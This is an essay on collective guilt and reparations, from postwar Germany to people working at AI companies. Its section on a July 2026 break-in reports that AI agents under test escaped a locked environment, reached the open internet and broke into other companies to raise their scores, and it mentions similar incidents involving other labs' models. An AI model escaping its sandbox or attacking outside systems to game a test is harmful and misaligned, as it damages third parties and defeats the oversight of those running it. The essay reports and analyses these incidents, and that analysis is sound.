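The danger Arendt described comes mainly from feeling guilty for what other people did. A man who feels guilty because he informed on a neighbour is likely to think about the neighbour, and he knows whom to apologise to. A young German who felt guilty about a murder that happened before she was born had done nothing she could confess or undo, so her attention could easily settle on herself. A 2006 study of non-Aboriginal Australians by the psychologists Colin Wayne Leach, Aarti Iyer and Anne Pedersen gives Arendt's view some support. Participants' anger about their own group's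 unfair advantages predicted their willingness to take political action better than guilt did.

The political theorist Giunia Gatta has recently defended guilt as a political idea. She thinks that writers on the subject worry too much about what privileged people will accept, and that the people who were wronged should be heard first. She borrows from Jaspers the idea that guilt is an inner feeling and also a situation that includes perpetrators, victims, bystanders and those who benefit. Jaspers let the victor decide who was politically guilty, which is one of the weakest parts of his theory. Gatta repairs it by giving this role to the victims, so that they can use the charge of guilt against the powerful.

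Gatta's main example is the murder of George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020. Courts convicted Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed him, of murder, and the officers who stood by of violating his civil rights. Gatta also attributes political guilt to the citizens who tolerated or benefited from a system that kept many Black Americans from good schools, mortgages and the polls. She thinks the word "guilt" makes it clear that they owe redress, rather than offering it as a kindness that eases their consciences.

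Gatta is right that victims should not have to soften a true accusation to spare people's feelings. But calling people liable also conveys that redress is owed, and it does so without accusing anyone of a fault. Gatta attributes political guilt to all American citizens who let such a system arise, which taken literally includes Black Americans and people who fought it all their lives. She can answer that some carry far more guilt than others, but that is still an awkward thing to say to a person who carries none. And because she recommends guilt partly for its political effects, she has to consider how the accused will react. She accepts that an accusation achieves nothing by itself if people refuse to hear it.

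How guilty people feel also doesn't match how much they have to answer for. Darnella Frazier, who was seventeen, filmed Floyd's death on her phone, and her video was important evidence at Chauvin's trial. She testified that she had lain awake at night apologising to Floyd for not having done more. Gatta counts this as metaphysical guilt at its most painful. Yet Frazier had acted publicly and, by Young's standard, had taken up political responsibility, while many people with much more to answer for felt no such guilt.

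## How much each citizen answers for: theories since 2000

Jaspers held every citizen liable for what the state had done, and Young made responsibility depend on taking part, but neither worked out how much any one person owes. Since 2000 several philosophers have tried to explain why citizens should pay for their state's wrongs, and their answers imply very different shares.

### A bill for 3.45 billion marks

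On 10 September 1952 West Germany signed an agreement in Luxembourg with Israel and the Claims Conference, which represented Jews living in other Western countries. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Communiqué regarding Restitution for Israel and the Jews* (1952), Israel was to get 3 billion Deutschmarks towards the cost of taking in Jewish refugees, and the Claims Conference was to get 450 million. The deal had met massive opposition in the cabinet, the governing parties and the West German public. JTA's *West Germany Signs 822 Million Dollar Reparations Pacts with Israel Govt* reports that Israel also agreed to make no further claims of its own arising from Nazi persecution.

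The two sides had negotiated the amount at Wassenaar in the Netherlands, whereas Jaspers had expected the victor to set it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2025 book on the talks, De Vita and Goschler say this was the first time that representatives of victims and perpetrators negotiated reparations after a genocide.

The Statistisches Bundesamt's *Bevölkerungsstand am 30.9.1952 und Bevölkerungsentwicklung im 3. Vierteljahr 1952* (1953) gives West Germany's population as 48,593,500. Split equally, DM 3.45 billion came to about DM 71 a person, or DM 68 with West Berlin's 2,169,500 people included. That was roughly what an average employee earned in a week, and the government spread the payments over more than a decade.

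According to EBSCO, East Germany refused to accept any responsibility or to join the negotiations. If its roughly 18 million people had also paid, an equal share would have been about DM 50. A former prisoner of the SS who settled in Cologne therefore helped pay the bill through taxes, but a former SS man who settled in Leipzig did not.

### The airmen over Dresden

In February 1945 British and American bombers destroyed the centre of Dresden in a firestorm and killed about 25,000 people. Almost any one crew could have stayed behind and the city would still have burned. The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz used the raid in *Complicity* (2000) to show the problem with holding people responsible only for the difference they make. Each of several thousand airmen would then be responsible for almost nothing, and hardly anyone would be responsible for the deaths.

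Kutz proposed instead that a person who intentionally takes part in a group's action is accountable for that action, however little his own part mattered. He need not want the result. A navigator who hates the mission still intends to do his part in the raid if he plots the course because that is his job in it. This principle provides a basis for Arendt's answer to the officials who said that someone else would have done their work. Kutz also thought that the right response depends on the person's role and on who is responding, so a survivor may demand something of the navigator that a stranger may not.

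Responsibility based on intending to do one's part in a collective act is much harder to apply to whole populations. Steinhoff, in *Two Failed Accounts of Citizen Responsibility for State Action*, imagines a volunteer in a battalion whose comrades commit a war crime while he is on leave. Although he chose to join the battalion, he took no part in the crime, and it seems implausible that he owes its victims compensation. Similarly, a German who paid his taxes and stopped at red lights in 1942 took part in the life of the state, but that is very different from intending to do his part in a deportation.

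Kutz's principle is easiest to defend when applied to a specific act. Someone who does his job despite private objections still takes part, unlike someone who refuses. Living under a dictatorship doesn't change whether people took part, although a threat may excuse them. People can't have taken part in anything that ended before they were born. The principle therefore identifies accomplices well, but it gives most West Germans of 1952 no reason to pay.

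### Pride

In "National Responsibility" (2003), Farid Abdel-Nour argued that people who are proud that "we" did something imagine themselves among those who did it, and so cannot exclude themselves when someone mentions what the same actions did to others. On this view, an American who is proud that his nation spread to the Pacific must also answer for how it drove other peoples off the land.

Pride in a national achievement makes a citizen responsible only for the actions behind it. A German who was proud of the conquest of France in 1940 had to answer for the occupation, and so for the trains that took Jews from France to Auschwitz, but a German who was proud only of Bach did not. Améry had asked more of young Germans, who in his view inherited Himmler along with Goethe.

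Abdel-Nour's view applies to dictatorships as well as democracies, because people can be proud of a dictator's victories. Dissenters are not responsible if they feel no such pride. Later generations answer for whatever they choose to boast about, so a boy born in 1950 could take on a responsibility that his more sceptical grandmother never had.

Fischer, in *Pride and Moral Responsibility*, argues that a person can be proud of something without being morally responsible for it, as long as his relation to it indicates that his life accords with some of his ideals. A grandfather may be proud of his granddaughter's swimming medal without thinking he helped win it. Abdel-Nour can reply that, for consistency, a man who is proud of his nation's victories should also be pained by its crimes. But being pained requires no payment, and it is hard to derive a debt of DM 71 from it. A rule that based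 what people owe on their pride would also exempt anyone who had kept a looted house and felt nothing.

### The mob and the polluting firm

David Miller, a British political theorist, used two models of collective responsibility in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). The first is a mob. Some rioters break windows, while others shout encouragement or just swell the crowd. All of them share responsibility for the damage because they share an outlook and contribute to the same atmosphere. The second is a worker-controlled firm. The majority votes to keep a process that pollutes a river, and later the firm has to pay for the clean-up. Miller thought the outvoted workers should bear their part of the cost, because they share the firm's benefits and had a fair chance to change its policy.

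Miller thought nations resemble both mobs and firms. Their members share beliefs that shape what the nation does, and they benefit from living in it. A person can be responsible for an outcome in this sense without being morally to blame for it. Disagreeing does not free a citizen from this responsibility. Under the mob model she has to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm, and under the firm model she has to help pay for it even if she objected. Miller thought dictatorship weakens the case for holding a people responsible, unless the ruler acts on beliefs that most of them share. He argued that later generations can't keep the advantages they inherit from the nation and disown its debts.

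The two models apply differently to Nazi Germany. The firm model does not fit, because nobody had a fair chance to vote against the deportations. The mob model fits the people who cheered, but it requires a shared outlook, and the Germans who least shared the regime's outlook included those it was persecuting. Holding all Germans responsible because many were antisemitic would repeat the mistake Jaspers warned against, treating a type as if it were a class.

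Benefit is the more promising ground for responsibility, and in some places the benefits were concrete. In Hamburg, the authorities auctioned the furniture and clothes of deported Jews to many thousands of ordinary buyers. But the benefits were uneven. By 1950, nearly eight million people in West Germany had fled or been driven from the east, many with only a suitcase, and it isn't obvious what advantages they had inherited.

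Some critics object more generally that nationality is an accident of birth and so should not decide what anyone owes. Miller answers in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality* that calling membership "morally arbitrary" begs the question, and he defends it as a source of special obligations. His reply is fair, but people who lost everything when Germany lost the war could still ask why membership should place as heavy a burden on them as on their neighbours.

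### Acting in the citizens' name

Anna Stilz took a different route in an article of 2011. She wanted to explain why citizens who never chose to join a state, and may have opposed what it did, must still help to repair the damage. Otherwise, she argued, states would be "responsibility-laundering machines" that commit grave wrongs for which no one is liable. Steinhoff quotes her argument at length, and it goes roughly like this:

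1. Each person has an equal right to freedom, but people cannot secure it by each enforcing it as they see fit.
2. So everyone has reason to accept a state that makes a credible job of interpreting and enforcing that right.
3. When such a state acts, it is exercising its citizens' rights for them, whether or not they agreed to join.
4. Its citizens therefore share the task of repairing the harm it does, even if they are not to blame for it.

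Stilz called this duty task-responsibility, to distinguish it from blame. Citizens bear it only in states that guarantee personal safety, basic subsistence, freedom of belief and expression, and equal rights with a democratic vote. In such a state, dissenters are liable like everyone else. The Third Reich met none of these conditions, so on her account Germans did not authorise its crimes.

Steinhoff answers by imagining a Philosophers' Protection Agency that protects him against his will, charges him for the service, and keeps him safer than the police do. The agency reasonably but wrongly concludes that his neighbour means to shoot him, and it takes the neighbour's gun. Steinhoff thinks it would be absurd for him to owe the neighbour compensation. He would benefit from authorising the agency, but he never did so, and he thinks the same is true of citizens and their state.

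A state makes one law for everyone in a territory, which a private agency cannot do, and that may well explain why people should obey the state. But it doesn't mean they authorised a war they marched against. "Authorise" seems the wrong word for something that happens to a person without her agreement.

The argument also applies to very few cases. In *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars* (2012), Endre Begby argues that it could cover only state actions that are unjustified but excusable, and that even the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not one of these. A programme of mass murder is much harder to excuse as an honest mistake about what citizens' rights permit.

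Another of Steinhoff's objections helps with the Luxembourg bill. He points out that if citizens have a duty to obey a democratic state's laws, they must pay a tax that the state sends abroad whether or not the state ever harmed anyone. For him this makes task-responsibility largely redundant. But West Germany in 1953 more or less met Stilz's conditions, so the duty to obey gave West Germans a reason to pay their taxes that did not depend on what they had done under Hitler, and it applies to later generations as well. That duty doesn't explain why parliament should have approved the payment. The reason for approving it comes from the state's own debt to its victims, which passed from one government to the next.

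Stilz told Steinhoff that where a democratic state sets up no compensation scheme, its citizens must campaign for one, or perhaps pay themselves. So a West German who opposed the 1952 agreement would have had to obey the law once it passed and, in Stilz's view, should have been arguing for the agreement.

### Citizens who mean it

Avia Pasternak's *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* (2021) comes closest to dividing an actual bill. Collins, in *Avia Pasternak, Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, sets out her order of preference. The people to blame should pay in proportion to their blame, if anyone can work that out. Failing that, the costs may fall on:

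- everyone about equally, if the state did wrong while reasonably trying to protect their rights;
- everyone, if the country is rich and the wrong was egregious;
- those who benefited from the wrong;
- everyone, if the victims were members of the same political community.

Where none of this applies, Pasternak turns to what she calls genuinely intentional citizenship. Citizens meet this standard if they knowingly take part in the state, for instance by obeying the law, paying taxes and voting, and would continue even if they could stop without undue hardship. Pasternak argues that people who act together give up full control over what the others do, and so accept a share of the result, good or bad. She would divide the cost equally among genuinely intentional citizens.

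A protester may hate her government's war and still be a genuinely intentional citizen, because she wants to belong to the state and improve it. But members of groups the state has mistreated, such as African Americans or Indigenous Australians, may take part only because they have no real alternative. Pasternak accepts that an equal division infringes their rights, though she thinks a state can sometimes justify it.

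Collins doubts the central idea. She finds it odd to treat joining in as a gamble on what the others will do, because people usually act together to gain control over something none of them could manage alone. She also doubts that the surveys Pasternak uses show that most people in democracies are citizens of this kind, since a person can tell a pollster that she feels strongly attached to her country and still regard it as her fate.

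Steinhoff makes a related complaint about an earlier version of the theory, using the example of a jury that frees a serial killer. The law releases a defendant if the jurors cannot agree, and only one juror votes "guilty". When the freed man kills again, it seems wrong to make that juror compensate the victim's family just because he served willingly.

This is the best objection, but it is stronger against individual jurors than against the public body they serve. If the court had broken the law in releasing the killer, the family could sue the state, and the juror would help pay through his taxes like everyone else, but he would owe nothing as a juror. Pasternak's theory has difficulty here because she uses willing participation to explain a cost that people bear mostly because they are members.

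Pasternak (2021) is much more lenient towards subjects of dictatorships. She writes that compensation schemes unjustly burden the ordinary citizens of highly authoritarian states, and that outsiders should "pierce the veil of the state" to reach those who share the blame. Iraq, for example, finished paying for the 1990 invasion of Kuwait only in 2022, long after Saddam Hussein's execution. Most Iraqis alive by then had been small children or not yet born when he ordered the invasion. In *Pasternak, A. Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, a review in Belarusian, І. Н. (2026) treats the question of citizens' responsibility as urgent for Eastern Europe.

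Intentional citizenship can justify making citizens pay for their state's wrong only if the state was democratic both when it did the wrong and when it pays. West Germany in 1952 meets only the second condition. Pasternak's other grounds still give some support for making its citizens pay. Many Germans had benefited, and some of the victims had been Germans, though most of the murdered Jews came from elsewhere, above all Poland. The wrong was as egregious as any. West Germany was not yet rich in 1952, but it had become so by the time it finished paying.

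### Who pays, and how much

These philosophers' theories imply answers for the official, the railway clerk, the silent citizen and the child born in 1940, although the philosophers did not discuss these cases.

| | Official | Railway clerk | Silent citizen | Child born in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Pays | Pays if he knew what the trains were for | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Abdel-Nour | Answers if he is proud of deeds that led to the crimes | Answers on the same condition | Answers on the same condition, despite his vote against Hitler | Answers only if she grows up proud of such deeds |
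| Miller | Pays | Pays | Pays if he gained from the regime or shared its outlook | Pays as an adult, from what she inherited |
| Stilz | Pays as a West German taxpayer | Pays as a taxpayer | Pays as a taxpayer | Pays once she earns |
| Pasternak | Pays because he is to blame | Pays as far as he is to blame | Pays if he benefited, or once the country is rich | Pays on the same terms once she earns |

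To show how the choice changes each person's share, suppose these four must together raise DM 284, the total of their equal shares. For participation, the official's part in the crimes counts seven times as much as the citizen's passivity, and the clerk's part counts twice as much as that passivity. For benefit, the citizen bought a Jewish neighbour's shop in 1938 for 3,000 marks less than it was worth, the official kept a looted carpet worth 900 marks, and the clerk saved 100 marks on a wardrobe at an auction. In 1952 the official earns DM 7,500 a year, the clerk DM 3,000 and the citizen DM 4,500. The child is twelve and earns nothing.

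| Rule | Official | Clerk | Citizen | Child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | DM 71 | DM 71 | DM 71 | DM 71 |
| Participation | DM 199 | DM 57 | DM 28 | DM 0 |
| Benefit | DM 64 | DM 7 | DM 213 | DM 0 |
| Income | DM 142 | DM 57 | DM 85 | DM 0 |

If people pay for what they gained, the citizen owes the most, even though he did less than the other two men. That seems right only if he still has the gain. Restitution laws in the western zones already allowed owners to reclaim such property, and if he has had to give the shop back, he should not also have to pay for it.

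The participation row depends entirely on the weights, and nobody knows how to choose them. Another official's lawyer would argue for two to one instead of seven to one, and no fact could settle the dispute. Dividing costs by blame can also leave people owing more than they can pay. If the authorities had somehow identified the guiltiest tenth of the population, each of them would have owed about DM 710, more than two months' average pay, and many would not have had the money. Pasternak gives similar reasons for thinking that states can rarely divide costs by blame. Collins asks why Pasternak then expects the method to work against the rulers of repressive states, where it should be harder.

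Income is easier to measure, and tax offices already do it. It isn't a measure of wrongdoing, but it doesn't need to be if the debt belongs to the state and the only remaining question is how to share a public expense fairly. A progressive tax would also take more from some of those who had grown rich under the regime. For these reasons, dividing the general bill by income seems the best rule, alongside trials for the guilty and restitution of particular property.

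West Germans' actual payments did not exactly match any of the rows. The money came from public revenue, which included a turnover tax on nearly everything people bought, so even a twelve-year-old contributed a little when she bought sweets. Collins points out that higher taxes, spending cuts and public debt almost always burden some residents, often the poorest, more than others, and argues that a government should have to justify this.

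### Paying without confessing

Konrad Adenauer told parliament in September 1951, in a statement that German History in Documents and Images reprints, that most Germans had abhorred the crimes against the Jews and taken no part in them. But he said that crimes "committed in the name of the German people" still demanded moral and material restitution. The first claim was far too kind to his listeners. The second does not depend on it, because the state would have owed the same amount however many Germans had supported the crimes.

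Paying tax does not admit wrongdoing, as a confession does, because the tax office taxes murderers and nurses alike. Nor did paying reparations bring Germany forgiveness. Germans called the policy *Wiedergutmachung*, which Facing History and Ourselves' *Transitional Justice in Germany* (2023) translates as "to make good again", while Israelis preferred *shilumim*, a biblical word for payments that does not imply that the payer is cleared of guilt.

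Still, the money was meant to have symbolic value. The German Historical Institute describes the agreement as a kind of collective payment from the German people to the Jewish people. According to the Alfred Landecker Foundation's *Restitution as a founding act*, the Jewish representatives saw it as belated recognition by their tormentors' successors, while the Germans hoped for atonement. Collins suggests that only the residents of the state that did the wrong can pay in a way that repairs its relationship with the victims. That gives another reason for charging the German child and not the Swiss one. In January 1952 Israelis rioted outside their parliament against taking money from Germany, and they probably wouldn't have rioted over a Swiss donation.

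But the more the payment expresses atonement, the stranger it is to collect it from a survivor in Frankfurt, whose taxes then help atone for the murder of her own parents. Perhaps 25,000 Jews lived in West Germany at the time, and exempting all of them would have cost everyone else about four pfennigs each. However, a general exemption would have required German tax offices to keep lists of Jews less than ten years after the war. Letting survivors claim the money back would have avoided that. Without some such arrangement, the best answer to her is that any atonement is the state's, and that paying taxes doesn't express her remorse, just as it doesn't express her approval of the new army.

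Some people in her position accepted the cost willingly. Jakob Altmaier, a Social Democrat of Jewish descent who had returned from exile and sat in the West German parliament, helped bring the two sides together, and his support was clearly not an admission of guilt.

An opponent whom the Nazis had imprisoned had a different complaint, because he had already suffered for his opposition. West Germany partly recognised this in its 1953 programme, which, according to Facing History and Ourselves, compensated people who had suffered for opposing National Socialism as well as for their race, creed or ideology. The usual rate for imprisonment was five marks a day, so an equal share of the Luxembourg bill would have cancelled out about two weeks of compensation. But the authorities refused compensation to many communists because those communists also opposed the new republic. A communist who had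 spent years in Dachau could therefore help to pay for his captors' crimes and receive no compensation himself.

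## What follows for people who work at AI companies

This section compares the form of arguments about responsibility, not the gravity of the deeds. Nobody who trains AI systems for a living is doing anything comparable to what Eichmann's office did. "Someone else would have done it" is as good or bad a defence for a careless engineer as for a murderer, although what the engineer did is far less serious. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) applied Arendt's phrase to the people who build AI, but added that "AI systems are not analogous to gas chambers". Jaspers, Arendt, Anders and Young all died before OpenAI and Anthropic existed, so conclusions about those companies' employees extend their arguments to a case they never discussed.

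The employees' situation differs from that of German officials in ways that affect the arguments:

- The harm is largely a risk. Evan Hubinger leads research at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives*, he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine* (2026) objects that nobody has a scientific way to check such figures.
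- The work may do a great deal of good. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, began as a biologist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recalls that he joined the field in 2014 because he thought AI would speed up the search for treatments.
- The American and British companies do not operate under a dictatorship. Their employees can publish, vote and go to court.
- Leaving costs money, sometimes a lot of it, but not life.

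The uncertainty and the benefits make it much harder to show that the work is wrong. But if some of it is wrong, the people who do it have fewer excuses than a German official had, because they can safely object or leave. Anyone who knowingly helps to impose an unjustified risk is also at fault even if no catastrophe happens, just as the drunk drivers in Feinberg's example are at fault even if they are lucky and hurt nobody.

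### The work and the company

An employee has two things to think about, what she does at work and what it means to belong to the company.

An employee of an AI company is morally responsible for her own work. Arendt told officials who called themselves cogs that a judge would ask why they had become cogs and stayed cogs, and the same question applies to anyone who is free to leave a job. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI from 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, came to ask himself that question. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which retells interviews from *New York* magazine, reports that the job at first felt to him like other mathematical research, with the philosophy and strategy left to somebody else. Then he looked at what the next models would probably be able to do, and it frightened him. Anders had described how people divide up their worries by job, and he wanted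 them to find out what their work was for, as Coxon did.

How much a person answers for still depends on what they know and contribute, as it did for the railway clerk. A researcher who makes models more capable contributes directly to what those models can do. An accountant who runs the payroll contributes about as much as she would at any large firm. The contribution of a safety researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour is harder to judge, because her tests can make a model less dangerous and can also make it possible to sell.

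A programmer who tested a system with reasonable care is not at fault if a criminal later uses it in a way nobody could have foreseen, even if the company has to pay for the damage. Yacobi (2025) therefore goes too far in *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Kant and Arendt to hold designers and programmers "fully accountable" for the outcomes of their systems.

Arendt held that a business partnership creates no political responsibility because its members can dissolve it. By the same test, a job doesn't either, because an employee can quit. An engineer may be guilty of something she did at OpenAI, and as a citizen she shares responsibility for what her government does about it, but joining the staff adds no further responsibility. If she resigns, she still bears any guilt for her past work and her share of responsibility as a citizen.

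Kutz would say that this separates people's contributions too neatly. A researcher who prepares data for a new model means to help build it, as each airman over Dresden meant to do his part in the raid, so on Kutz's view the researcher is accountable for the model together with everyone else on the project. Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies* puts Anthropic at around 5,300 people. Kutz's view is plausible for a single model but less plausible for everything a company of that size does, because someone who builds a tool for chemists does not intend to take part in another team's test of hacking skills.

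Young would reject Arendt's conclusion, because Young based political responsibility on taking part in the processes that produce injustice. In a 2006 article she suggested that people decide how much to do by considering their power, their privilege, their interest in the matter and their ability to act together. AI researchers rank high on most of these. Rival companies compete to hire them, and they share offices with people who have the same worries. On Young's view a quiet resignation wouldn't be enough, because the person who leaves hasn't asked anyone else to stop.

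Arendt could answer that the researcher contributes to a dangerous race through her own actions, so her part in it is already a moral matter. The two views have much the same implications for the researcher, but they differ over the accountant, who has probably done nothing wrong. Arendt would ask no more of her than of any other citizen, while Young would expect her to use her position, for example by signing a letter. Young seems right about this, although the demand is modest.

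### "Others will build it anyway"

Arendt thought Eichmann had never pictured what he was doing, and Anders thought most people could not. Neither description suits AI researchers very well. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that the more senior the employee, the greater the concern. These people have pictured the worst outcome and gone on working, mostly for a reason that can be set out in steps:

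1. Several companies and states are able to build very powerful AI, and some of them will.
2. How dangerous it is depends largely on how carefully its builders train, test and restrict it.
3. Our company is more careful than the others.
4. It can influence the others, and the law, only if its own models are among the best.
5. So the world is safer if our company builds them.

Amodei defends the second step when he rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

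This is a lesser-evil argument, and a more serious one than most of those Arendt heard. The typical civil servant made his after the war to excuse what he had already done, whereas AI researchers make theirs beforehand, and it might be true. But another difference from the German cases counts against it. Hans Calmeyer, who decided petitions in The Hague, held a post that somebody would have filled whatever he did. The people who founded Anthropic in 2021, after leaving OpenAI, created a new competitor, which may lead the other companies to move faster.

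### The pledge to pause

Arendt feared that accepting lesser evils would gradually lead people to accept greater ones. One remedy is to set a stopping point in advance. Anthropic did this in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules that required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

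The third version of the policy, of 24 February 2026, no longer contains that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were so slow that newer models had replaced the ones under study. The political climate had turned towards competition and growth. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company alone. For example, the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft would probably require help from national security agencies.

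Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it recommended for the whole industry. It added public goals for safety, regular risk reports and, in some circumstances, outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the company's argument that some commitments make sense only if rivals match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind and safety would suffer. It also points out that the company did not lower any existing safeguard.

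In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi says that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change, argues that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar promises. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that the commitment was binding. A commenter on the post's LessWrong copy recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding.

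Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing the change openly and before it reached the higher levels. It could have kept the pledge and defined those levels so loosely that it would never have to stop. But a promise to stop even if rivals carry on matters only when they do carry on, and Anthropic withdrew the promise because they were doing so. If falling behind is always worse for safety, the reason it gave also supports every further step, for as long as some competitor is less careful.

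The company has since shown that it will accept some delay. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. That is a significant delay when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes his view that a general pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", and his assurance that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This assurance is weaker than the old pledge, which was supposed to work even if the company did not change its mind.

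### What would have to be true

Whether the argument succeeds depends partly on how competitors react. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 10 per cent if the careful company did not exist. If the company enters the race, it has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the risk if it wins is 6 per cent. If its entry makes competitors hurry, so that the risk if one of them wins rises to 13 per cent, the overall risk is 9.5 per cent, slightly lower than without the company. If the risk when a competitor wins rises to 15 per cent instead, the overall risk is 10.5 per cent, and the company has made things worse even though it is as careful as it claims to be.

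So at least the following would have to be true:

- Others would build equally dangerous systems about as soon without the company.
- Its extra care reduces the danger by more than its competition adds.
- It needs to be at the front to have this influence.
- It will stop when the evidence says it should, and outsiders can tell if it doesn't.
- Its racing doesn't spoil the chance of an agreement under which everybody slows down.

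There is evidence for some of these. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own, and that their principles helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. But TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, so one company's refusal may not change the outcome.

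In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Amodei's account of his influence on rivals. He argues that when a company races towards superintelligence to set a good example, it encourages others to copy its safety practices but also to race. He adds that the company could set the example from second place, and that Amodei admits this.

Zarkesh (2026), who used to accept the argument, makes the most searching criticism of it in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026 after almost two years. He describes how the company moved by stages from doubting whether to do capabilities research at all, to staying near the frontier without speeding it up, to thinking it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He thinks the company and its staff are sincere and have made real sacrifices. But he objects that their justification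 depends on their rivals being worse, which gives them a reason to keep thinking so, because anyone who came to think better of OpenAI would become less comfortable about their own work.

Like Arendt's warnings about lesser evils, this is a reason to be suspicious of the argument but does not refute it, since rivals might really be worse. Still, each company can justify itself in the same way. Huxiu observes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended their speed by calling the competition more dangerous, and at most one of them can be the most careful.

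Even a company that had judged the odds correctly would be risking the lives of people who had no say in it, and Jonas thought nobody was entitled to do that. The company can answer that doing nothing leaves those people at greater risk. That answer would be more convincing if outsiders could overrule the company. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, reports that Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt training only if the Commerce Secretary proved to one court in Washington that there was an imminent danger. The order to halt would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin understands why the company would not trust a hostile administration with wide powers, but thinks it should then have left more power with the states. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part of the draft that limits state laws.

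The argument is still unproven for the companies, mainly because nobody knows how much they speed each other up. It works better for some individuals. A safety researcher whose tests have stopped a dangerous release can point to that, as Calmeyer could point to the people he had saved, and a less careful successor might have allowed it. A researcher who makes models more capable has a harder case, because his daily work adds to the danger and any benefit has to come through the company's general influence. He would do well to write down now what would make him leave, and show it to somebody who will remind him.

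### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents got out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two other companies to score higher on the test. One of them, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had already detected an intrusion when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. On 28 August, Nolan reports, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

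Criminal guilt, one of Jaspers's four kinds, probably applies to nobody at OpenAI, unless someone saw what the agents were doing and let them continue. No court can try an AI agent, and breaking into a computer is generally a crime only if a person does it knowingly or on purpose. Marks wrote of this and similar incidents that "no one asked them to do this".

Political guilt in Jaspers's sense belongs to the citizens of a state, so OpenAI's employees do not have it as employees. But companies can also be liable without fault. Like someone who keeps a tiger, OpenAI chose to keep something dangerous for its own purposes, so there is a good case for making it pay for the damage, although courts have not yet settled whether strict liability applies to AI agents. The company would pay rather than its engineers. Hugging Face can ask a judge to decide what, if anything, it is owed, whereas Jaspers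 left the terms of political liability to the victor.

Moral guilt is a matter for the people who planned, approved and watched the test. Some may have kept quiet about doubts over the test environment to avoid a delay, while others may have done everything that seemed sensible at the time. Outsiders can't tell who did which, and Jaspers thought each person had to work that out with honest friends. Nobody involved can blame the agents, a move that the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, quoted by Carnegie Council, calls "moral outsourcing".

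Blame also changes with time because, as in Eatherly's case, it depends on what a person knew when they acted. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists what other companies disclosed over the next two months. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. A Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and Google's Gemini had got into three companies in May. An engineer who trusted such a test environment in June may have made an understandable mistake, but by October these disclosures had warned her of the risk.

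Metaphysical guilt, the guilt of surviving while others are murdered, hardly applies to a break-in that killed nobody. An engineer may well feel ashamed of the break-in, but calling her shame metaphysical guilt would make the term nearly meaningless.

### Is AI like the atomic bomb?

Early in 2026 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* said the rise of AI was as dangerous as the invention of the atomic bomb. Huxiu compares the researchers who have left their companies with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Critics think comparing AI to the bomb distorts the question of responsibility. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, complains that the magazine lumped together chatbots, drones and combat jets, and that talk of a "killing machine" makes the danger seem to come from the technology itself. Its article argues that "machines do not simply act", because people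 deploy them. The institute would rather discuss systems that already help decide who gets a loan or which posts a website removes.

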